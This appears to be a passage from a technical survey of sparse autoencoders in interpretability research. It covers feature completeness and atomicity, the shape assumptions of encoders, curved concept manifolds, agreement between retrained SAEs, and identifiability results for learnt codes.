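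"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a smaller SAE is complete using SAE stitching, which adds features from a larger SAE one at a time and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked and is called novel. If the error rises, the stitched SAE now represents the same information twice, and the feature is called a reconstruction feature. Groups of reconstruction features then replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE. Testing every combination would take too long, so features are classified by the maximum cosine similarity between their atoms and any atom in the smaller SAE. For GPT-2, a value below 0.7 predicted fairly well that a feature would be novel.

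Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768 features. Adding them to the smaller SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar feature in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 3.29 when this feature was active and 2.70 on other inputs. The larger SAE's error rose half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. Differences between training runs can't explain most of the missing features, because 94% of features had a close match when the SAEs being compared were the same size.

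To test atomicity, they trained a second SAE, or "meta-SAE", on the atoms of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 atoms of its own and used about four for each input. It decomposed a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words starting with a capital E. To check the decompositions, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of one feature's parts and asked which of five features they matched. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE similar in size to the meta-SAE.

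Adding the missing features improves reconstruction, which is direct evidence of incompleteness. The evidence against atomicity is less conclusive. The meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the atoms. It also favours sparse decompositions, so it may pick out parts that the network doesn't use. And an "Einstein" feature could share directions with "science" because the two are related, even if the network doesn't build one from the other. Still, the experiment shows that the larger SAE's features can often be described readably in terms of the smaller one's, which is hard to reconcile with either dictionary being uniquely correct.

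### Each encoder assumes a shape for concepts

Dorrell's conditions concern the loss, but the encoder also favors some codes over others. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that the common encoders multiply the input by a matrix, add a bias and then move the result to the nearest point of a permitted set. For a ReLU encoder, that set contains all codes without negative coordinates. For a TopK encoder, it contains only those that also have at most k active coordinates. The set determines the region of inputs on which each coordinate can be active.

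A ReLU coordinate is active on one side of a flat boundary, and so is a JumpReLU coordinate, which also sets values below a learnt threshold to zero. Suppose three concepts occupy the positions 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. Any half-line that includes 2 also includes 1 or 3, so neither kind of coordinate can be active for the middle concept alone. Without a bias, TopK divides the space by angle. Doubling an input doubles all its inner products and leaves the same k coordinates on top, so TopK can't separate concepts that differ only in magnitude. TopK is also limited by its fixed number of active coordinates.

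Hindupur and colleagues found these failures in synthetic data. ReLU and JumpReLU had low F1 scores for a cluster that no straight line could separate from the rest. TopK poorly reconstructed concepts whose dimension was larger than k. The same limitations appeared with the vision model DINOv2 and a small language model trained on artificial languages.

Their alternative, SpaDE, measures the squared distance from the input to a set of learnt points called prototypes, then gives the nearest ones non-negative weights that sum to 1. With prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 and a suitable scale, an input at 2 has the code (0, 1, 0) and one at 2.5 has the code (0, 0.5, 0.5). The middle concept now has its own coordinate, and the number of active coordinates can vary. SpaDE separated both kinds of cluster well. But fixing the sum of the weights also assumes that one coordinate can rise only if another falls,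 which suits separate clusters better than features that a network adds together. Hindupur and colleagues therefore recommend choosing an encoder to fit what is known about the data.

### Curved sets of activations

Some concepts form a curve. For example, a network can arrange the days of the week in a ring, with Sunday between Saturday and Monday. The natural code for a ring is one angle, but a linear decoder can't turn a single number into a point on a circle. So an SAE has to use several atoms, and the sparsity penalty affects how many.

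Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Four atoms pointing right, up, left and down can reconstruct every point with at most two positive coordinates and the rest zero, and the mean L1 norm is 1.27. With twelve evenly spaced atoms, each point still needs at most two, but the mean L1 norm falls to 1.02. The L1 penalty is therefore lower with many atoms that each cover a short arc. It doesn't determine where the arcs begin, because turning all twelve atoms by 10 degrees leaves the mean L1 norm unchanged but gives almost every point a different code.

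In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a curved set. In capture, one small group of atoms reconstructs the whole set, with no more atoms than the dimension of the flat space that contains the set. In shattering, different regions use almost entirely different atoms. In dilution, neighbouring regions share some atoms, but no small group accounts for the whole set. They mixed 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions and trained TopK SAEs on the mixtures. A very small k led to shattering, k near 4 to capture, and a large k to dilution.

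They then found curved arrangements for days, colours, temperatures and years in layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation along these curves changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses them. They trained five kinds of SAE and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They then reconstructed each curve by adding the most useful atoms one at a time. On average across the curves and SAEs, reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of atoms needed for capture, so these SAEs diluted the curves.

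Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of temperature, where one feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Most of the SAEs represented calendar years with some features for the decade and others for the last digit, which were active every ten years. Each description is accurate for its feature, but none shows that the years form a continuous sequence.

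Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the disagreement between retrained SAEs, since many sets of atoms can cover the same curve equally well. They chose concepts that vary continuously, so we can't tell from their evidence what share of a network's features are curved. They also caution that calling these structures manifolds is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

### Using a code that is not the true one

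A code can be wrong in these ways and still keep all the information. In the dog example, adding the first coordinate of the merged code to the second divided by √2 recovers the parent's strength. A classifier that uses both coordinates therefore finds every dog, while one that uses only the first misses a third of them. Setting the first coordinate to zero removes "dog" from other dogs but leaves labradors unchanged. Chanin and colleagues are therefore most concerned about uses that depend on a single coordinate, such as monitoring a model for biased or deceptive behaviour.

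Leask and colleagues think SAEs may be useful even without canonical units, and they advise trying several sizes for each task. Their tests support this advice. No size was consistently best across eight data sets at predicting properties such as language or sentiment from a single SAE feature. Larger SAEs were generally worse at removing one concept without disturbing others, though not every increase in size made the results worse.

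For curved concepts, the natural unit is a group of features. Bhalla and colleagues look for groups by fitting a statistical model to which features are active together unusually often or unusually rarely, after controlling for all the other features. On Llama, this method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the directions of the atoms didn't separate the known groups. The method works less well when a feature belongs to several groups, and they call it a workaround until better methods exist.

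Matryoshka SAEs (Bussmann et al., 2025) change the training objective by applying the idea behind nested dropout to groups of atoms, so the first group must reconstruct the input without the rest. This discourages gaps in a broad feature, because the narrower atom that would fill a gap is missing from the first reconstruction.

This helps only partly in the dog example. Suppose the error is the sum of two squared errors, one from reconstructing the input with the first coordinate alone and one from using both. The true code has an average error of 0.1, because the first reconstruction omits c for labradors. The merged code has an average error of 0.2, because the first reconstruction omits labradors entirely. Unless the L1 penalty is very strong, the true code now has the lower loss. But tilting the first atom about 13 degrees towards c, while keeping the second perpendicular to the first,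 lowers the error to 0.076 and the mean L1 norm to 0.389. The "dog" coordinate is then correctly active for every dog, but its atom includes some of the labrador feature, much as Dorrell's second condition predicts for narrow dictionaries.

Nested training also leaves each atom as a single direction, so no single atom can represent a curved concept. Bhalla and colleagues tested five architectures, including Matryoshka SAEs, and found dilution on average across the five. Chanin and colleagues propose building the hierarchy into the model with penalties that treat related features as a group or a tree, but they did not test these penalties.

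## How far retrained sparse autoencoders agree

To compare two SAEs trained with different random seeds, we need a way to match the atoms in one to the atoms in the other.

### Measuring agreement

The order of the atoms is arbitrary, so atom 5 in one run may correspond to atom 900 in the other. Researchers compute the cosine similarity between every atom of one dictionary and every atom of the other, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. Suppose one dictionary has atoms at 0° and 60° in the plane, and the other has atoms at 40° and 100°. Both atoms of the first dictionary are closest to the one at 40°, so matching each to its nearest neighbour gives an average similarity of 0.85 but leaves the atom at 100° unmatched. The Hungarian algorithm pairs 0° with 40° and 60° with 100°, which gives an average of 0.77.

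Song and colleagues use this average as their score, ignoring signs so that opposite atoms count as identical. What counts as a high score depends on the number of dimensions. In eight dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.68 with the nearest of 16 other random directions. In 768 dimensions, the similarity is only about 0.15, even with the nearest of 16,384.

To compare codes as well as atoms, Nelson and colleagues apply the same matching to the coordinates and measure the overlap of the supports, which is the number of coordinates active in both codes divided by the number active in either. They also measure the distance between the codes relative to their average length. Two codes can be close even when their supports differ considerably. For example, (5, 1, 0.2, 0) and (5, 1, 0, 0.2) have a support overlap of 0.5, because two of the four coordinates are active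 in both, but the distance between them is less than 6% of their length.

### Paulo and Belrose's comparison

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 atoms, on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs, so only the random starting weights differed. They ran the matching twice, once on the decoder's atoms and once on the corresponding rows of the encoder matrix. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 atoms, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

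A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so the threshold is not especially strict. According to an earlier EleutherAI post on the work, the threshold excludes over 99% of the features for which the encoder and decoder matchings disagree. The post also reports that more than 30% of the features in a Pythia SAE with 131,000 atoms still had no counterpart under a looser rule, which requires only that the two matchings agree, however low the similarity.

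Training more SAEs slowly recovers more of the missing features. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35% of the features in any one run had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell as runs were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero. Some features might therefore never reappear, although this extrapolates from only nine runs.

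Some unshared features are interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted the feature's activity with a score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to fragments of words, often in other languages. On average, though, features that appeared in more runs had better explanations.

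Agreement fell with wider SAEs and larger k, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose use the trends for k and training length to argue that feature absorption is not the main cause of disagreement, because absorption becomes more common with smaller k and longer training, yet the runs agreed more under those conditions.

Sharing a seed can also make SAEs look more alike. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. In 2024, Balagansky and colleagues matched Gemma Scope features across neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think their success probably depended on the shared seed.

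### A higher figure from Song and colleagues

Song and colleagues argue that retrained SAEs can reach high agreement. They trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on Pythia-160M and 65,536 atoms on Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens for each. For each type of SAE, they tried several sparsity settings and reported the one with the highest average similarity between matched atoms.

| Type of SAE | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
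|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard, with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

A gated SAE decides which coordinates are active separately from how large they are, and trains with an L1 penalty.

Common features agreed better than rare ones. In the TopK SAE for Pythia, features active on at most 2.4 tokens per million had an average similarity of 0.51, while the 33 most common features averaged 0.96. Matched features with higher cosine similarity also tended to have more similar meanings. A language model compared their descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10 and gave an average of 8.3 to pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 to pairs below 0.11, though it scored only 20 pairs in each group.

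The figure of about 0.80 is a mean similarity, while Paulo and Belrose's 30% is the share that passed a threshold. If half of the pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the other half 0.62, the mean would be 0.80 but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. But the choice of measure explains only part of the gap. In the Pythia comparison, 83% of pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Combined with the mean of 0.82, this implies that more than half were above 0.7, although Song and colleagues did not also require the encoders to match.

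Differences in settings probably explain much of the rest. Song and colleagues used half as many atoms on Pythia as Paulo and Belrose did, and chose k to maximise agreement, settling on 20, the smallest value they tried. According to Paulo and Belrose's results, both choices should raise agreement. The shorter training should have lowered it. Song and colleagues attribute the 30% figure to standard SAEs, which would make low agreement a problem that TopK solves, but Paulo and Belrose obtained that figure with TopK.

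The two papers conflict over the L1 penalty. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more agreement among SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than among TopK SAEs, and Leask and colleagues found counterparts for 94% of features in another GPT-2 comparison. Song and colleagues found more agreement among TopK SAEs on both their models. Inactive atoms may account for some of this difference. Many atoms in their standard SAE for Pythia were almost never active, so training did little to move them to the same place in both runs. The gated SAE had fewer such atoms and scored 0.74 despite its L1 penalty. The best L1 penalty on Pythia was also the strongest of the six they tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher. Neither paper varies the model, the width and the number of inactive atoms separately, so the cause remains unclear.

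### Knowing the right number of atoms

The score of 0.97 on synthetic data mentioned earlier came from an easier problem, in which the SAE had the correct width and k. The standard SAE's score of 0.63 on that data is close to what random atoms would score in only eight dimensions.

Agreement fell when the number of atoms didn't match the number of true features. With 160 atoms for 80 true features, the best-matching atoms had an average similarity of 0.95 with the true features, but the average between two runs was only 0.77. Song and colleagues explain that several learnt atoms can match the same feature well, so different runs can settle on different ones. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, because the first figure covers only the 80 best atoms while the second also includes the other 80. With 80 atoms for 800 true features, the similarities were 0.75 with the true features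 and 0.60 between runs, because no run had enough atoms to represent every feature.

In another synthetic test, Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into ten groups and made some groups much more common than others. The SAE gave a disproportionate share of its 80 atoms to the common groups. A language-model SAE could therefore face both problems at once, with spare atoms for common features and none for rare ones, even if its total width were roughly right.

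### Restricting where the atoms can point

In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy, Archetypal SAEs, which require every atom to lie in the convex hull of the data. Each atom is therefore a weighted average of activations and cannot drift towards regions that contain no data. According to Nelson and colleagues, the constraint made dictionaries more similar across runs, although similar dictionaries can still give different codes.

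Song and colleagues warn that the constraint may reduce what the dictionary can represent. In the dog and labrador example, the activations are 0, p and p + c, and their weighted averages fill a triangle with those three corners. The triangle contains no non-zero multiple of c, so the constraint excludes the true labrador atom but allows the merged atom, which points along p + c. The constraint can therefore make runs agree on a code that differs from the one that generated the data.

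### Why a stable dictionary does not give stable codes

The first section gave an example of two encoders that represent the same point differently with the same three atoms. Nelson and colleagues prove a more general result. For any k ≥ 2, they construct a dictionary for which every continuous encoder with at most k active atoms has a continuous alternative that also uses at most k atoms and gives the same reconstructions. If the dictionary's special plane, described below, contributes to any reconstruction, the two encoders use different supports on some inputs.

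For k = 2, one such dictionary has the atoms

e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1), u = (2, 1)/√5, v = (1, 2)/√5.

Either pair, e₁ and e₂ or u and v, can produce every point in the plane. For example, (4, 5) is both 4e₁ + 5e₂ and 2.24u + 4.47v. We can rewrite any encoder's reconstruction using either pair, and at least one of the two rewritten codes has a different support from the original code. For larger k, the proof adds k − 2 perpendicular atoms outside this plane and leaves their coefficients unchanged.

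This theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but it doesn't show that SAEs learn them. All the atoms in the construction lie in a k-dimensional subspace, so the dictionary could reconstruct only data close to that subspace. The rival encoder may also be more complex than a matrix multiplication followed by TopK. Still, the result shows that measuring agreement between atoms can't replace measuring the codes.

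### Conditions for nearly unique codes

The restricted isometry property rules out such dictionaries but is impractical to check. Nelson and colleagues apply the same inequality, with constant δ, only to combinations of atoms that the data produce. For any two inputs in the data, the inequality must hold for every code that uses only atoms active for at least one of them.

Their second theorem compares two SAEs that both satisfy this condition with δ below 1 and reconstruct every input to within ε. It also requires that:

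- every atom is the only one shared by some pair of supports in the data;
- the codes on each support spread out over a region of positive volume.

If ε is small enough, the two dictionaries and their codes nearly agree up to the order and signs of the atoms.

Like Hillar and Sommer's proof, the argument identifies atoms by intersecting the subspaces that the supports span, but it allows for error. Since both SAEs reconstruct the same varied points well, each subspace from the first SAE must lie close to one from the second. The isometry condition keeps different subspaces far enough apart that small errors can't change the matching.

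In the explicit bounds, ζ measures how varied the codes on each support are, and B is the greatest length of any activation. With α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²), define

ρ = (1 + 2/α) · 2√k ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)).

Matched atoms then differ by at most 2ρ, and matched codes by at most

2ε/√(1 − δ) + 2√k ρ(B + ε)/(1 − δ).

Both bounds shrink to zero as ε does, but the theorem applies only when ρ is at most √(1 − δ)/4. In the experiments below, k is 40 and every activation has length 1, so even with the most favourable values, δ = 0 and ζ close to 1, ε can be at most about 0.0066. The TopK SAE for Pythia had a mean squared error of 0.166, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.41. The theorem does not apply to this SAE because that error is roughly 60 times too large.

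The isometry condition is also hard to confirm. Nelson and colleagues take the set S of the 2k atoms that respond most strongly to an input, form the matrix Dₛ from those atoms, and average the squared differences between the eigenvalues of DₛᵀDₛ and 1. For random atoms in 768 dimensions with k = 40, this average is about 0.10. The TopK SAE for Pythia scored 0.183, so its 80 squared differences added up to about 14.6. A zero eigenvalue, which would mean that the atoms are linearly dependent, would add only 1 to that total. A low average therefore suggests a well-behaved dictionary but doesn't prove that δ is below 1.

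Nelson and colleagues corrected the theorem after its acceptance at a 2026 conference. While translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, they found that one assumption was too weak. It guaranteed k inputs with varied codes that share a support in the first SAE, but the proof also needed the codes of those inputs to share a support in the second. They fixed this by requiring codes to fill a region of positive volume. The Lean version checks the explicit bounds, but not the step that derives the varied codes from the new assumption.

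### Better encoders and real activations

Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to a TopK SAE, adding one at a time. AbsTopK keeps the k coordinates with the largest absolute values, so a coordinate can be negative and the dictionary no longer needs opposite atoms. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a penalty based on the isometry measurement. The multistep version also replaces the encoder. Starting from z = 0, it computes

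z ← AbsTopK(Sz + W(x − b))

five times, where S is now a learnt matrix, W is the usual encoder matrix and b is a bias. The first step is an ordinary encoder. In later steps, S can correct for the way that overlapping atoms inflate each other's coordinates.

All the SAEs had 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, with k = 40. The synthetic data came from 4,096 independent random atoms. For each dictionary, Nelson and colleagues also computed codes with orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), a slower method that adds one atom at a time and refits all the coefficients each time. The last column of the table gives the support overlap when OMP replaces the encoder.

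| Data and model | Squared error | Atom similarity | Support overlap | Relative code distance | Overlap with OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.882 | 0.172 |
| Synthetic, AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.557 | 0.914 |
| Synthetic, iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.558 | 0.913 |
| Synthetic, multistep iSAE | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.020 | 0.997 |
| Pythia, TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 | 0.350 |
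| Pythia, AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 | 0.398 |
| Pythia, iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 | 0.472 |
| Pythia, multistep iSAE | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 | 0.343 |

In the TopK result on Pythia, retrained runs agree more on atoms than on codes. The atom similarity of 0.813 is close to the figure from Song and colleagues, but the support overlap of 0.398 means that two runs typically share about 23 of the 40 active coordinates. This is far more than the 0.4 that two random sets of 40 would share on average, but a researcher who lists the active features for one sentence would still get a noticeably different list from the second run.

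TopK does badly on the synthetic data partly because the true features there can be negative. Representing both signs would take two opposite atoms per feature, or 8,192 in all, but the SAE has half that many. This need not contradict the score of 0.97 from Song and colleagues, whose theoretical account of TopK allows negative coordinates.

The multistep encoder almost solved the synthetic problem with independent random atoms, but on Pythia it had the lowest support overlap of the four models, along with the best reconstruction. The pattern was the same on DINOv2, a vision model, where the multistep encoder cut the squared error from 0.237 to 0.191 while the overlap fell from 0.585 to 0.356. On a harder synthetic test, with true atoms in clusters, the overlap was 0.873, between the results for independent atoms and those for real activations.

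On Pythia, the multistep iSAE had slightly lower support overlap than TopK, but its codes were much closer together, with a relative distance of 0.297 compared with 0.492. This suggests that much of its disagreement is in weakly active coordinates, which matter more for listing every feature than for finding the strongest ones.

### Three causes of disagreement

A weak encoder is the easiest cause to test, because we can keep the dictionary and replace the encoder with OMP. For AbsTopK on the synthetic data, this raised the support overlap from 0.487 to 0.914, so the two runs had learnt nearly the same atoms but their encoders weren't producing the right codes. On Pythia, the same replacement lowered the overlap from 0.631 to 0.398. Some of this drop may come from errors in OMP, which is not an exact solver, but these results don't suggest that the simple encoder was the main problem on Pythia.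 It may even have increased the overlap, since two similar matrix multiplications tend to give the same result when several codes are nearly equally good.

Retrained autoencoders can also disagree because several solutions are equally good, so even perfect training could produce different dictionaries or codes. Examples are the dictionary with atoms e₁, e₂, u and v, and a circle of activations that atoms can divide into arcs starting at any point.

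The third possibility is imperfect optimisation, in which one solution is better but training stops before reaching it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the SAE loss, and suggest that TopK makes them worse because its output jumps when the set of active coordinates changes. Agreement rose with training time in their experiments and in those of Song and colleagues, so some runs had not finished converging. Nelson and colleagues also think that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle on real activations, because the multistep encoder agrees less even though its lower error shows that it can represent better codes.

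That evidence is also consistent with the runs reaching different but equally good solutions. A more flexible encoder can reach more codes with the same error, so its runs may have more ways to differ. To separate the two causes, we would need to compare the losses of individual runs after very long training. Runs that kept different dictionaries but had the same loss would be equally good by the training objective. If one run had a clearly lower loss, the other would have stopped before reaching the best solution available. Nelson and colleagues report one error for each type of model, and the other two papers don't compare agreement with the losses of individual runs, so the published results can't settle the question.

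Having too few atoms could make either problem worse. Nelson and colleagues raise this possibility for their 4,096-atom SAEs, and it fits the low agreement that Song and colleagues found with 80 atoms for 800 features. Differences in training data can't explain Paulo and Belrose's result, because their runs used the same data in the same order.

### Whether the disagreement matters

Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a "bare minimum" for some uses of SAEs. They argue that if a network has one true mechanism and two SAEs suggest different ones, both SAEs can't be correct. Paulo and Belrose draw a different conclusion from the same kind of evidence. They regard an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, one of many ways to divide them into categories that can be divided further.

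These positions conflict only for some claims. Suppose one run describes the coloured shapes with six atoms and another with nine. Both descriptions of the activations are accurate, and either could help someone predict which shape the network has seen. But if the claim is that the network builds its vectors by adding a colour to a shape, only the six-atom dictionary is right, and a method that returns either one at random can't support the claim. Nelson and colleagues' argument therefore holds for claims about mechanism, but it doesn't apply to a feature tested directly for a particular purpose, such as detecting a topic in new text.

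Song and colleagues give practical reasons for wanting agreement even under the looser view. Labelling thousands of features takes a lot of work, and researchers can reuse the labels only if the features reappear. When a company shares features learnt from private data, outsiders can't check them against that data, so a feature's reappearance in several runs is one of the few signs that it isn't an accident of training.

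Greater agreement did not make SAEs more useful in the tests that Nelson and colleagues ran on Pythia. AbsTopK had the most similar atoms and the highest support overlap, but it scored 0.906 at identifying known concepts from its features, against 0.909 for TopK. It also did worse at removing an unwanted correlation from a classifier (0.330 against 0.381), though that test sets features to zero, which may favour TopK. Agreement is easy to raise artificially. If every run used the same fixed random dictionary, the atoms would agree perfectly even though none had been learnt from the data.

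Disagreement between SAEs most weakens claims about what a network lacks. Paulo and Belrose cite the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and use the list to check a property such as "a model will never lie". But about a third of the features in one Pythia run were missing from all eight others, so a feature's absence from a single SAE is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

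## Assumptions that narrow the set of possible codes

Two perfectly trained runs can still differ by any relabelling that the model's assumptions allow. Under the rule from Xi and Bloem-Reddy in the first section, a relabelling is allowed if it turns one permitted decoder into another and one permitted distribution of codes into another. We can use this rule to compare assumptions beyond independence, few coordinates and sparsity.

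### Two sources of freedom

Suppose two models, with decoders g_a and g_b and code distributions P_a and P_b, produce the same distribution of data. Let h = g_b⁻¹∘g_a be the relabelling that takes the first model's codes to the second's.

- If z comes from P_a, then g_a(z) has the distribution of the data.
- Decoding codes from P_b with g_b gives the same distribution. Since g_b is one-to-one, undoing it turns the data back into codes distributed as P_b.
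- So h(z) has the distribution P_b, and h connects two permitted distributions as well as two permitted decoders.

If a relabelling of the latent codes keeps both the decoder and the latent distribution within the permitted classes, the original and relabelled models cannot be distinguished with any amount of data. The relabellings that remain are therefore those allowed by both the decoder assumptions and the distribution assumptions.

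The theorem assumes that decoders are one-to-one. It therefore covers an SAE with an overcomplete dictionary only if we restrict the latent space to codes sparse enough that no two decode to the same point. The decoders must also have the same range, which is only roughly true of separately trained networks. Finally, noise must not hide differences between the noise-free distributions. Ordinary Gaussian noise meets this condition, but discrete data usually violate it. Suppose each data point is one black or white pixel, and the code sets the probability of white. The data look the same whether every probability is ½ or half the probabilities are 0 and half are 1.

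As the first section explained, linear ICA determines the code up to reordering and rescaling its coordinates, while factor analysis determines it only up to rotation and reflection. The factor analysis result requires both a Gaussian code distribution and a linear decoder. Rotating each code by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin preserves the Gaussian distribution, but no linear decoder can undo this rotation, so the linearity assumption rules it out.

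We can remove the rotations from factor analysis by requiring a triangular decoder, in which the first output depends only on z₁, the second on z₁ and z₂, and so on. Xi and Bloem-Reddy extend this to nonlinear decoders in which each output increases with the last coordinate it depends on. If the distribution of codes is fixed and has positive density everywhere, and there are as many latent coordinates as data dimensions, the code is completely unique.

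But this uniqueness depends on the order of the data variables, just as Darmois's construction gave a different code when it started with x₂ instead of x₁. Two laboratories that choose the same order will get the same code whether or not the order is right, so their agreement is not evidence for that order.

### An observed label or time index

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) adds an observed variable u, such as a class label or a time index. It assumes that the latent coordinates are independent given u, that their distributions vary with u, and that the decoder is the same for every value of u.

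For example, suppose two coordinates are independent standard normals under the first label, and under the second label z₁ has variance 4 instead of 1. The density under the second label divided by the density under the first is ½exp(3z₁²/8). A smooth change of coordinates h that preserves both distributions rescales both densities by the same factor at each point, and this factor cancels in the ratio. The ratio must therefore be the same at z and h(z), so h can change z₁ only by flipping its sign. The rotation that sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) fails because the ratio drops from 0.73 to 0.5. A third label that gives z₂ variance 4 determines z₂ in the same way, so only sign flips remain.

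This example fixes the variances in advance. The iVAE of Khemakhem and colleagues learns them from the data, so its coordinates can also be reordered and rescaled. In general, the model describes each coordinate's distribution with k statistics, such as z² in the example, whose weights depend on u. With n coordinates and at least nk + 1 values of u across which the weights vary enough, the statistics are unique up to an invertible linear map and a shift. This map can mix statistics from different coordinates. Further conditions on the statistics and the decoder usually rule out such mixing, so the coordinates are known up to their order and a separate function of each one.

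Gaussian codes in which only the means change with u are an exception, because rotating the codes and the means together leaves the data unchanged.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with five sources and 40 time segments, using the segment number as u. The average correlation between the true sources and the matched coordinates was above 0.95. An ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the sources. The data met the assumptions by construction, so the experiment tests the training method rather than the assumptions.

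The published paper also claimed a result for discrete data, but the researchers withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof. They still think their experiments strongly suggest that recovery is possible with such data. Xi and Bloem-Reddy are more doubtful because discrete outputs contain little information about a continuous code.

### Known dynamics

A researcher who knows how a system changes over time can require the code to change in the same way. Ahuja and colleagues study systems in which the code changes from z to m(z) at each step, where m is a known mechanism and the decoder stays the same.

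Suppose f and h∘f are both valid encoders. If an observation has the code z in the first, the next observation has the code m(z). In the second encoder, these codes are h(z) and h(m(z)). The second encoder must also obey the mechanism, so

h(m(z)) = m(h(z)).

This means that h commutes with m, so applying them in either order gives the same result. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the maps that remain possible are exactly the invertible ones with this property.

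Suppose the data are points on the line x₂ = 2x₁, and each point doubles its distance from the origin at every step, so the mechanism is m(z) = 2z. The point (1, 2) has the code 1 under both the plain code and the cubed code, so the mechanism predicts that the next code is 2 in both cases. The plain decoder maps 2 to (2, 4), which is correct, but the decoder for the cubed code takes the cube root and returns about (1.26, 2.52). Knowing the mechanism therefore rules out the cubed code.

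Multiplying the code by a constant commutes with doubling, so the scale of the code remains undetermined. Other maps also commute with doubling, such as h(z) = z(1 + 0.1 sin(2π log₂|z|)), with h(0) = 0. Doubling z adds 1 to the logarithm, which leaves the sine unchanged. This map is a homeomorphism, but the sine oscillates faster and faster near zero. If h must have a derivative at zero, it can only be multiplication by a constant, because h(z) = 2ⁿh(z/2ⁿ) for every n and the right-hand side approaches h′(0)z as n grows.

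A second known mechanism removes even the choice of units. Suppose that at some known steps the code increases by 1 instead of doubling. Commuting with doubling gives h(0) = 2h(0), so h(0) = 0. Commuting with the increase then gives h(n) = n for every whole number n. Doubling also gives h(½) = ½, h(¼) = ¼ and, in the same way, h(z) = z for every fraction whose denominator is a power of 2. These fractions come arbitrarily close to every number, so a continuous h must be the identity.

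Researchers rarely know the real mechanisms exactly. If they have only a list of possible mechanisms, they may mistake one for another. Suppose the list contains doubling and multiplication by 8, but only doubling occurs. The cubed code is possible again, because (2z)³ = 8z³ and the researcher can explain the data as multiplication by 8. If both mechanisms occur, the cubed code is ruled out, because cubing turns multiplication by 8 into multiplication by 512, which is not on the list. More varied data can therefore reduce the ambiguity, while adding mechanisms that never occur to the list can only increase it.

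### Pairs that differ in one factor

Sometimes a researcher can observe the same scene before and after a change. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022) studies pairs of observations whose true codes are z and z + δ. δ is unknown, but the same change must shift the encoder's code by the same amount from any starting point. On the saddle-shaped sheet (u, v, uv), raising v by 1 always shifts the code (u, v) by (0, 1). It shifts the code (u + v³, v) by (1, 1) when v starts at 0 and by (7, 1) when v starts at 1, so the second code does not meet the requirement.

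If the changes point in as many independent directions as there are coordinates, and the maps are smooth enough, only affine maps (a linear map followed by a shift) remain. These still allow the entangled blob code (a + b, a − b), because moving the blob one unit to the right always shifts the code by (1, 1). But if each change alters only one true coordinate, and training requires each shift in the learnt code to have only one non-zero entry, the affine map must send each axis to an axis. This leaves only reordering, rescaling and shifts. The method works even when the coordinate that changed is unknown and the coordinates are not independent.

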